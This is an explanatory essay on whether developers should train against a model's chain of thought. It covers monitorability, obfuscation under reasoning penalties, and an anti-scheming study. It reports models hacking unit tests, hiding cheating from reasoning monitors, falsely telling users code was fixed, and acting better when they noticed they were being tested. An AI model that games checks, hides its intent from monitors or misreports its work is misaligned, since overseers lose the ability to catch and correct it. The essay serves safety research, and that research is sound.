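# Should Training Pressure Ever Fall on a Model's Stated Reasoning?

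## What a model's stated reasoning is and how training can act on it

An AI model's stated reasoning, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working on a task, before its final answer or action. On a mathematics problem it can run to thousands of words, including false starts and corrections. On a programming task it may contain a plan for the next change to the code and thoughts about why the last one failed. Developers read this text, or have a second model read it, because it often reveals things that the final answer does not, such as a plan to cheat. A monitor is a person or model that reads a model's reasoning, its actions or both to detect misconduct.

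Training produces a model's stated reasoning and can also change it. A developer could reward reasoning that looks honest and penalise reasoning that contains a plan to cheat. Researchers disagree about whether that is wise. Some want to apply no reward or penalty to the reasoning, so that it stays informative. Others want to train it directly, hoping that better reasoning will lead to better conduct. A third group would leave the reasoning private and grade a separate account that the model writes for its readers. Which approach is right depends a good deal on what kind of text a chain of thought is.

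### Working memory and account

Models first wrote out their reasoning because people prompted them to. Adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to a question made language models noticeably better at hard problems. Developers then began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these "reasoning models" as ones that "show their working".

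Writing out its reasoning helps a model because of how it computes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, explains the mechanism. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a stack of layers. The results of a late layer can return to an early one only through the token just written, which the model takes as input when it computes the next. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack has room for must therefore pass through the text, so the chain of thought serves as working memory, as paper does for someone doing long division.

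Korbak and colleagues add a second claim, that people can by default understand what the model writes there, because a model that has learned language from human writing tends to use words in their ordinary senses. The architecture does not guarantee this. They also distinguish tasks that require a model to write down its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to. Misconduct that takes long planning falls mostly in the first group. Quick, simple misconduct may need no writing, and a monitor will catch it only if the model happens to write about it anyway.

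Models need to write out their reasoning for a shrinking share of tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This is already visible in Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported safety researchers' view that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In a system card quoted by the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)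 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The working-memory argument still holds for long chains of steps, but the number of steps models can complete without writing them down is growing.

The same text can also be written to suit a reader. When an ordinary model reasons aloud because a prompt told it to, its reasoning has come under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Developers of reasoning models also have readers in mind, although these models are supposed to differ on this point. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on training a reasoning model, that it gave the model's reasoning a conversational, first-person style because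 users found that more engaging.

Nothing in the text marks which sentences the model uses to work out its answer and which it writes only for a reader. Some may do neither job well. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics, where a program can check each step, and found that correct answers often came with invalid written reasoning, more so on harder problems. The experiment had no monitor for the model to hide its reasoning from.

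### How reinforcement learning works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and it works by trial and error. DeepSeek published enough detail about an early version of its model, R1-Zero, to show the steps:

1. The model receives a question and makes several attempts at it, each consisting of reasoning followed by an answer. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions at a time.
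2. A grader, which is a program or another model, scores each attempt. The score becomes the reward. For mathematics, DeepSeek's grader compared the final answer with the known one; for code, it ran the program against a set of tests.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question.
4. It then adjusts the model so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely. The cycle starts again with new questions.

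The third step compares attempts by calculating each one's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Other terms in the algorithm limit how much one update can change the model.

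The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning. R1-Zero's grader checked the answer and whether the reasoning was between the proper markers, but did not evaluate the reasoning's content. Yet every sentence in a successful attempt became somewhat more likely, whether or not it was useful. Over 10,400 training rounds, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in it as the model began to recheck its steps. The grader did not directly reward length or rechecking, but both spread because they led to right answers.

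Output supervision grades only a model's final answer or action. Process supervision grades the steps of its reasoning as well, or instead. Both are open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests so that they pass no matter what its program does. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the DeepSeek work published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that graders that are themselves models are easier to exploit than fixed rules. For that reason, DeepSeek did not use model graders for any of R1-Zero's mathematics and coding tasks.

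### Three routes from training to the reasoning

Training pressure is any effect of training, intended or not, that makes some kinds of text more likely and others less. It can reach the chain of thought by three routes, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 model is an example of all three.

**A grader scores the reasoning.** R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. To fix this, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. DeepSeek also built a safety grader from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and this grader scored the entire response, including the reasoning. Its helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

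These rewards do not all carry the same risk. A model rewarded for using a single language can switch to it and still write down everything it wrote before. But a model can avoid a penalty on harmful content either by dropping the harmful plan or by keeping the plan and no longer mentioning it. The second outcome is obfuscation, in which the reasoning no longer reveals a behaviour that the model still carries out. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI produced it in an experiment. Length penalties also count as training on the reasoning, because the grader computes them from the reasoning text, even if it only counts the words.

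**The model imitates examples of reasoning.** Developers train the model on these examples, without using a score, to make it more likely to produce similar text. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples this way, and people checked the results. R1 mostly writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. For a later round of training, DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning samples, after removing chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

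DeepSeek warned that this human-sounding style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users", since it reflects the company's engineering rather than human-like intelligence. Filtering the examples could also make monitoring harder, because the model gets less practice in writing whatever the developer removes. A filter that removed every mention of cheating would work a little like a penalty on mentioning it. OpenAI also found that training on text generated by models can increase "controllability", roughly a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. A model with that ability is better able to keep information out of its chain of thought.

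**Grading the answer changes the reasoning indirectly.** In a mild case, R1-Zero came to mix languages in its reasoning, which made it harder to read, although no reward targeted this habit. Rewards for a good-looking answer can also spill over into the reasoning, since the same network writes both and the answer builds on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe two subtler effects that involve people. If human raters can see the reasoning while they judge the answers, their opinion of it affects the scores. And if developers use a monitor to find reward hacking, fix the flaw and train again, they fix the flaws that models wrote about, so the hacks that survive from one training run to the next are those that don't show in the reasoning.

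Any training that changes the model will affect its chain of thought, even if the developer keeps graders from reading it and is careful about examples. "No pressure on the reasoning" therefore cannot be taken quite literally.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Two different complaints about a chain of thought are easy to run together. One is that the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. The other is that a reader cannot tell from it what the model is up to. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence, here mainly the chain of thought, what the model is doing. (UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, with actions and outputs counted in the evidence.)

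A chain of thought can be an incomplete record of a model's reasoning and still let a monitor detect cheating. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave a model a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, so if the tests passed, the model must have subverted them. In one chain of thought, the model considered a trick with the program's clock and called it "arguably cheating". If the text had contained only that remark about the trick, and nothing about how it came up, what else the model weighed or why it went ahead, it would have been a badly incomplete record of the model's reasoning, but a monitor could still have used it to detect the cheating. In another attempt at the same kind of task, the model hacked the tests, wrote nothing about doing so, and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

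Faithful reasoning can also be hard to monitor. Guan and colleagues point out that perfectly faithful reasoning in French is no use to a monitor that cannot read French. Generally faithful reasoning also helps little if the one thing it leaves out is the misconduct. They score monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. By this measure, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, even though nobody had shown the reasoning to be faithful.

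Training can also make reasoning less faithful without making it much less monitorable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined methods that teach models to reason more briefly. It measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning predicted the model's answers to related questions, and monitorability by whether the reasoning revealed that something planted in the question had influenced the answer. Faithfulness mostly fell, while monitorability was mostly preserved. In one example, the reasoning became about 70% shorter and lost faithfulness but remained monitorable. For someone mainly concerned with catching misconduct, evidence that a kind of training makes reasoning less faithful is therefore a weaker argument against that training than it may seem.

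### An older version of the problem

Judges, government agencies and other officials often have a legal duty, known as a reason-giving requirement, to state the grounds of their decisions. Legal scholars have long disputed what the duty achieves. Some think it improves the decisions themselves, because officials who must write down grounds for others to examine will find that they cannot defend some decisions, and will decide differently. Others think it mostly produces rationalizations, reasons composed to support a decision reached on other grounds. A developer who grades a model's reasoning is similarly betting that pressure on the written account will also change the model's conduct. Evidence that the duty improves official decisions would give that bet some support. But if officials only learn to write more acceptable reasons, a developer should worry that a model will do the same, and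 that its monitors will then be reading rationalizations. The comparison is far from perfect, since an official can choose how to respond to criticism, whereas training alters the model directly. It is still useful because researchers have studied officials who must give reasons for much longer than they have studied models that write them.

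## The case for keeping rewards and penalties off the reasoning

OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. A secondary reason was to stop rivals from training their own models on the text. Since then, OpenAI has tried to grade only a model's answers and actions during reinforcement learning, not its reasoning. It has sometimes graded the reasoning by accident, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses.

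A model learns to keep whatever graders mark down out of its answers. If no grader reads its reasoning, it has no such incentive to keep those things out of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the network's activations, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a well-graded answer. Both may therefore contain things the model has learned not to display, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the reasoning as a private space where the model can think what it likes without punishment for "thought crimes".

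Pachocki would keep rewards and penalties off the reasoning because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and nobody is likely to have one soon. Developers therefore have to check by observation whether their methods for making models behave well have worked, and he thinks this ability to check arguably matters more than the methods themselves. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that the reasoning can show signs of a model's goals before the model has done anything wrong, and that it can reveal a faulty test or a model that knows it is being tested. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak calls it luck that developers can read the reasoning at all. Ten years ago, researchers expected to build agents whose reasoning nobody could read, which would have left developers with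 only the agents' behaviour to go on.

### A ban or a default

People who oppose training on the reasoning disagree about how strict the rule should be. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, calls it "the Most Forbidden Technique" and would allow no exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI developers belong to, is less strict. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

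Korbak and colleagues do not propose a ban either, and would let a developer grade the reasoning if doing so dramatically improved the model's alignment and made the model only slightly harder to monitor. They ask developers to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards for new models, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability drops partway through training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version.

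They are undecided about showing the reasoning to the public. Users who could read it might report problems, but they might also be offended, and a company worried about its reputation or lawsuits would then be tempted to train the reasoning to look safe. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publication for much the same reason. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning for users, so that the original can stay as it is.

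### The coding experiment

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Bowen Baker and colleagues followed a reasoning model, of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, while it trained on programming tasks. In each task, the model received a partly written code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. (Unit tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code works.) The model alternated between reasoning and actions such as opening or editing files. It could either write the missing code or subvert the tests.

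Baker and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to act as the monitor. One version saw only the model's actions, and the other also saw its reasoning. The version that saw the reasoning was far more effective, catching almost every hack that the other caught, plus some that the other missed. The model often stated its plans openly, writing things like "Let's hack". Baker and colleagues expect the reasoning to help even more as models write more code, because a stated plan to insert a bug is easier to find than the bug itself in 10,000 new lines.

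Up to this point, nothing the monitor found affected the model's reward. The model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the training tasks, and each time the staff noticed one, they fixed the bugs that allowed it. The cheating rate then fell sharply.

Baker and colleagues then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in the reasoning, and compared the result with a model trained without this penalty. The monitor saw the reasoning but not the actions in this experiment, because they wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone.

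The penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised model and cheated less often. But it still cheated, and the monitor could detect almost none of the remaining cheating. Anyone relying on that monitor would have thought the model had almost stopped cheating, when it had cut down only somewhat and had mostly stopped revealing when it cheated.

Baker and colleagues concluded that light pressure on the reasoning can make models more capable and better behaved. But developers will find it hard to know when to stop, because it is hard to measure when a model starts to hide its intent. The researchers advised "extreme caution" even with light pressure, and recommended against strong pressure on the reasoning of the most advanced models until someone finds a way to apply it without causing them to hide their intent.

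The monitor in this experiment saw the model's reasoning but not its edits to the code, which limits what the result shows. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy pointed out that hiding was the easier option for this model, since it only had to change what it wrote and could go on cheating as before. If the monitor had also seen the edits, the model would have had to disguise those too, and solving the problem honestly might have been easier to learn. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their penalised model could hack as it did only because the monitor could not see its actions. Their experiment is good evidence that penalising the reasoning alone can cause obfuscation, but much weaker evidence about a monitor that sees everything.

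### Why a penalty can work first and backfire later

A made-up example helps explain how the same penalty can both reduce cheating and teach a model to conceal it. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average. A cheat always passes, so with no penalty it earns 1 whether or not the model mentions the cheat in its reasoning. The model therefore gains nothing by hiding it.

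If training subtracts 0.8 points whenever the model's reasoning reveals a cheat, a stated cheat scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is less than an honest attempt scores. An unstated cheat still scores 1, because the monitor finds nothing to penalize.

Reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average, and it can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Suppose that early in training, 50 of 100 attempts are honest, 49 are openly stated cheats and one is an unstated cheat. The average reward is 0.308. Honest attempts earn 0.092 more than that, so they become more common and stated cheats become rarer, as the developer hoped the fine would ensure.

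Suppose that later 90 attempts are honest, four are stated cheats and six are unstated cheats. Cheating has fallen from 50% of attempts to 10%, but the average reward has risen to 0.428, which is more than an honest attempt receives. So training has begun to push the model away from honest work and towards cheating without saying so.

A stated cheat earns 0.2 less than an honest attempt and an unstated cheat earns 0.6 more, so honest attempts stay above the average only while stated cheats are more than three times as common as unstated ones. The penalty makes stated cheats rarer, so its early success brings closer the point where honest attempts fall below the average. A larger penalty would not change the outcome, because it never applies to unstated cheats.

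The outcome in the example is worse than what Baker and colleagues observed. With enough training, the model in the example would cheat silently on every task, but the penalised model in their experiment still cheated less than the unpenalised one.

The developer could instead check the model's actions. Suppose a check of the finished code cancels the point for 70% of cheats, whatever the reasoning says, and never cancels an honest pass. A cheat that the reasoning doesn't mention now earns 0.3 on average, which is again less than honest work earns. The table gives the average reward under each arrangement.

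| | No penalty | Fine on stated cheats | Fine and check of actions | Check of actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Openly stated cheat | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unstated cheat | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column shows the arrangement that opponents of grading the reasoning prefer. Honest work earns the highest reward there even without the penalty, and a cheat earns the same reward whether or not the model states it. If the penalty is added, a model that cheats anyway gets a higher reward by not stating the cheat.

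The harder the task, the larger the share of cheats the check must catch. If the model can solve a problem honestly 40% of the time, the check must catch more than 60% of cheats. If the model can solve it honestly only 10% of the time, the check must catch more than 90%.

The example also generously assumes that the check's misses are random. Real checks tend to miss the same kinds of cheat each time, and a model can learn which ones. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model under various checks of its output. Simulated checks with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, prevented cheating at least as well as realistic monitors that had started out equally or more accurate. So pressure on actions can also teach evasion, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports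 that it can even make the reasoning less revealing. The argument for still putting the pressure on actions is that if the check fails, a developer who has not graded the reasoning has it as a second source of evidence.

### The monitorability tax

To keep a model easy to monitor, a developer must use more computing power, accept slightly lower capability, or both. OpenAI calls this the "monitorability tax".

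In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, the largest with roughly a hundred times as much computing in the first stage of training as the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and varied how long each one reasoned before answering. A small model that reasons at length can often match a large one that answers quickly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing per answer. If the developer used that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, the answers would be somewhat better, but the reasoning would be harder to monitor than the small model's.

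The exact size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It also tested capability on the kinds of tasks the models had trained on, and did not count the time users would spend waiting for the longer reasoning.

Giving up rewards on the reasoning has a similar drawback. The penalised model in the coding experiment solved more tasks honestly, and a developer who follows OpenAI's rule gives up that improvement. Baker and colleagues thought the improvement was too small to justify losing an effective monitor. Someone training a small model for a narrow job, where a monitor matters less, could reasonably decide otherwise.

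The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to apply the same principle to other choices. For example, they might turn down a new algorithm that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum also warns that commercial pressure could lead companies to give up readable reasoning. A company that sacrifices some capability to preserve it is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, which is presumably one reason the Forum proposes norms for the whole industry.

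### The training signal left unused

This can look perverse, because a plan to cheat is exactly the kind of thing that training is supposed to correct. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer whose monitor finds such a plan can read it and know that it is bad, but must not penalise the model for writing it. If the cheat then gets past the check on the model's actions, training will even reinforce the plan.

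Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of Korbak's co-authors, has made a general argument that supports this complaint. Every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Models can fool graders of answers too, yet developers train against those graders all the time, and Nanda asks why other signals should meet a stricter standard. But he was defending research on training with a model's internal activations. In the same exchange, reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he accepted that training on the chain of thought turned out to be very different from training on final outputs.

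Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that a developer needs at least one detector that training has not touched. If the developer trains only on behaviour and the bad behaviour disappears, the reasoning can help show whether the model has improved or has just become better at fooling the grader. If the developer has also trained on the reasoning, one would expect clean reasoning in either case.

Matt MacDermott, whose argument the same post summarises, gave a numerical example of the difference between training against a detector and using it only as a test. In his example, ten of 100 training methods produce an aligned model and the other 90 produce a misaligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains a model with each method and discards those that fail, nine aligned and nine misaligned models remain, so the chance that a model that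 passes is aligned rises from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead makes passing the test part of the training objective, and the test is easy to get around, nearly all the models learn to pass and the chance stays at about 10%.

This argument assumes that getting around the test is easier than becoming aligned. If it were harder, training against the test would be the better choice. The coding experiment suggests that a monitor that sees only the reasoning is fairly easy to get around, but it doesn't show whether better monitors are too. Discarding models that fail the test is also a form of selection, so a developer who did it often enough would eventually pick models that pass without being aligned. Korbak and colleagues give a similar warning about repeatedly fixing whatever a monitor finds.

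Developers can act on what the reasoning reveals without rewarding or penalizing it. OpenAI's staff fixed the bugs that allowed the two widespread hacks, and a developer can also improve the check of actions or go back to an earlier version of the model. These measures don't help much with a model that writes about harmful goals but does its work properly, because a grader of actions would find nothing to mark down. Advocates of the rule would still leave such text alone because they want the warning. Redwood Research describes how even weak pressure might remove it. If a model mentioned a wish for power in a tiny fraction of its attempts, and a grader marked those attempts down, the model might learn to stop mentioning it. General tests of monitorability could miss the change, since the rest of the model's reasoning would be as informative as before.

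The objection has some force, and most defenders of the rule allow for it. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some ways of grading the reasoning could substantially improve alignment, and they warn that preserving today's reasoning unconditionally could mean missing them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise accepts that process supervision may turn out to be right even if it makes models harder to monitor. Some training might not have that drawback. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report a method that makes reasoning more informative to monitors. People still disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Schoen complains that AI companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

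The rule is also becoming harder to apply. Pachocki writes that current models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so the text they grade has become harder to separate from the text they leave alone. Partly for this reason, Pachocki says, OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". Redwood Research cautions against focusing too heavily on this rule, because training on the outputs of earlier models, or on graded answers, may harm monitorability more than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning. Pachocki hopes to supplement reading a model's reasoning with monitors that directly access the network's internals.

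## The case for training the reasoning directly

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning preserves only what the model happens to write there, and recent models write less that helps a monitor. *astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now. Some researchers would therefore train models to write reasoning that a monitor can use. OpenAI's coding experiment slightly supports this approach, since the penalised model solved more tasks honestly.

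People who favor training the reasoning directly have different goals. Some want the steps to be correct. Others want the model to reason from written rules before it acts, in the hope that its actions will then follow them. Still others want the reasoning to help a reader better predict what the model will do. Success at one of these goals is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model can write a flawless proof that reveals nothing about its aims, or quote a rule and then break it.

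The general argument for this kind of training starts with Neel Nanda's point that every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours more training on such stand-ins, and adds that they seem to have worked so far, since today's models are helpful and honest in most contexts. But most of those stand-ins are based on what the model does or tells the user. Whether they work as well on the reasoning seems to depend on what the developer is trying to achieve.

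### Correct steps

The oldest reason for grading reasoning is that a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in 2022 on grade-school word problems. Grading only final answers produced about as many correct answers as grading the steps, and took less human labelling. But they needed feedback on the steps, or a grader that imitated that feedback, to get correct steps as well. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14% in the best earlier work.

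Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder competition problems in 2023. They trained a grader on about 800,000 individual steps labelled by people, then had a model attempt each problem many times and used the grader to pick the best attempt. Its picks were right on 78% of the test problems, compared with about 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. The researchers did not train the problem-solving model against the grader, so the study shows that a step grader can judge finished work well, but not how training against one affects a model's reasoning.

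Most developers then chose to reward mainly final answers rather than individual reasoning steps. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* reviews how several companies trained reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. In the most common recipe, the model first imitates examples of long reasoning, then goes through reinforcement learning based mainly on whether its final answers are correct, and then trains on general tasks graded by other models. Checking an answer takes less work than checking every step. DeepSeek tried step graders while developing R1 but gave them up, partly because it is hard to define a step outside mathematics and partly because models learn to exploit the grader.

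Developers still judge the quality of reasoning at other stages of training. For Qwen3, Alibaba discarded examples whose reasoning showed guesswork, contradicted the final answer or made no sense. MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a grader that turned out to give longer responses higher scores. The model learned to write longer responses, and MiniMax had to recalibrate the grader repeatedly as it detected this.

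The review also describes how filtering examples could teach a model to cheat without saying so. If the check on answers has a flaw, some of the examples that pass will involve cheating, and a judge of the reasoning will throw out only those in which the model admits to cheating.

Preference training, in which a model learns to write responses that a grader rates highly, carries a similar risk. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) found that it can make a model's explanations less faithful. The grader rewards the answer and explanation together, so a model can score well by pairing a good answer with an explanation that sounds right but played no part in producing it. The paper's remedy is to show the grader which parts of the input influenced the answer. Unfaithful explanations matter less in mathematics, where a step is valid or invalid however the model came to write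 it, but someone reading the reasoning to find out what a model is doing also needs the steps to reflect how it reached its answer.

### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason about its safety policies. In earlier methods, developers used their rules only to label examples, and the model had to work out the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules, in four steps:

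1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and collects the reasoning and answers. The reasoning refers to the rules, since they are in front of the model. A grader that also has the rules filters the results.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the reasoning and the answers. The model now has to recall the rules by itself.
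4. It applies reinforcement learning, with the same grader scoring new attempts.

The third step puts training pressure directly on the reasoning. In the fourth and last step, according to BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from an organisation that runs AI safety courses, the judge scores the model's final responses without seeing its reasoning. So the company best known for not grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning has also used examples to shape it before that stage.

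OpenAI can do both without contradicting itself because training a model to imitate examples doesn't lead it to search for loopholes as reinforcement learning does. The model can still learn any bad habits in the examples.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks o1, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to pay for something on a porn site without the police tracing it. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, reviews the policy on helping people break the law and decides to refuse. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and rival models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

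Other researchers have adapted the method for smaller budgets. *STAR-1* (2025) uses about a thousand examples, with written policies for eight categories of harm. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains weaker models to imitate the reasoning of stronger ones, and finds that larger teacher models gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts. Copying from a stronger model probably makes a mismatch between stated reasoning and behavior more likely, because the weaker model might not have been able to produce that reasoning itself. OpenAI's model imitated reasoning it had produced itself when given the rules.

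Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, calls deliberative alignment excellent for teaching a model which rules to follow, but says it would scare him as the main strategy for alignment. He compares it to telling a person to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. That works if the person and the manual's author broadly agree about what is right, but otherwise thinking harder may only help the person do the wrong thing more skilfully.

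### The anti-scheming test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried the method on scheming, which is closer to Mowshowitz's worry. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers wrote a short set of principles that require a model to take no covert actions, report any violations, share its reasoning and intentions with people, and accept no rationalization for breaking these rules. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about the principles before acting.

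They measured the effect by counting covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. The tests covered more than 180 simulated environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A separate test used conversations more like ordinary use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller improvement. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods, and it does not fully understand why the results differ.

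One possible explanation is that the models had become better at recognising tests. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from the reasoning, and fewer when the researchers inserted such remarks. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary capability training had made these remarks more common. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore come from models behaving well when they think they are being tested.

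The researchers could find this out only because the models wrote about being tested. OpenAI states that this kind of probing works only if the model can express its thinking "without optimization pressure on the chain of thought". Yet the training had taught these models to fill their reasoning with approved principles. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* lists as an open question whether that much imitation leads to obfuscation. The results are partly reassuring, because remarks about testing increased after the training, so it clearly hadn't taught the models to keep such thoughts out of their reasoning. But the principles don't forbid noticing a test, whereas they do forbid deception. It would be more worrying, and harder to detect, if the models had learned to stop writing about deception.

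### A reward for being predictable

To make reasoning more informative, a developer could reward the model whenever a monitor reads its reasoning and reaches the right verdict. MacDermott and colleagues examined such rewards in *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025). According to Anwar and Bakker, the gains were limited and inconsistent, possibly because a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little guidance on how to change its text. The developer also needs to know the right verdicts, which means deciding in advance what misconduct to look for. But much of the appeal of reading the reasoning is that it may reveal misconduct nobody thought to look for.

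The first of these difficulties may not always arise. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper from the same group, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of +1 when the monitor's verdict was correct and −1 when it was wrong. This worked well enough that they used it as the benchmark for other methods to match. But they could tell whether a verdict was correct because they had built the opportunity to cheat themselves and knew exactly how the model could exploit it. A developer looking for unknown misconduct can't check verdicts this way.

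Their alternative needs no monitor or answer key. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable. The reward is based on the mutual information between reasoning and output given the prompt, written I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. This measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

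On a given coding prompt, a model might write a real program half the time and hard-code the answers that the tests expect the other half. If its reasoning always makes clear which is coming, the reader gets one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the model writes the same sort of reasoning in both cases, the reader learns nothing about which is coming, however sensible the text sounds.

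Anwar and colleagues proved that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee that it will work. If the reasoning adds nothing about the output, a monitor that reads it cannot do better than one that sees only the prompt. If it does add something, that may be the wrong thing. They split the total into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

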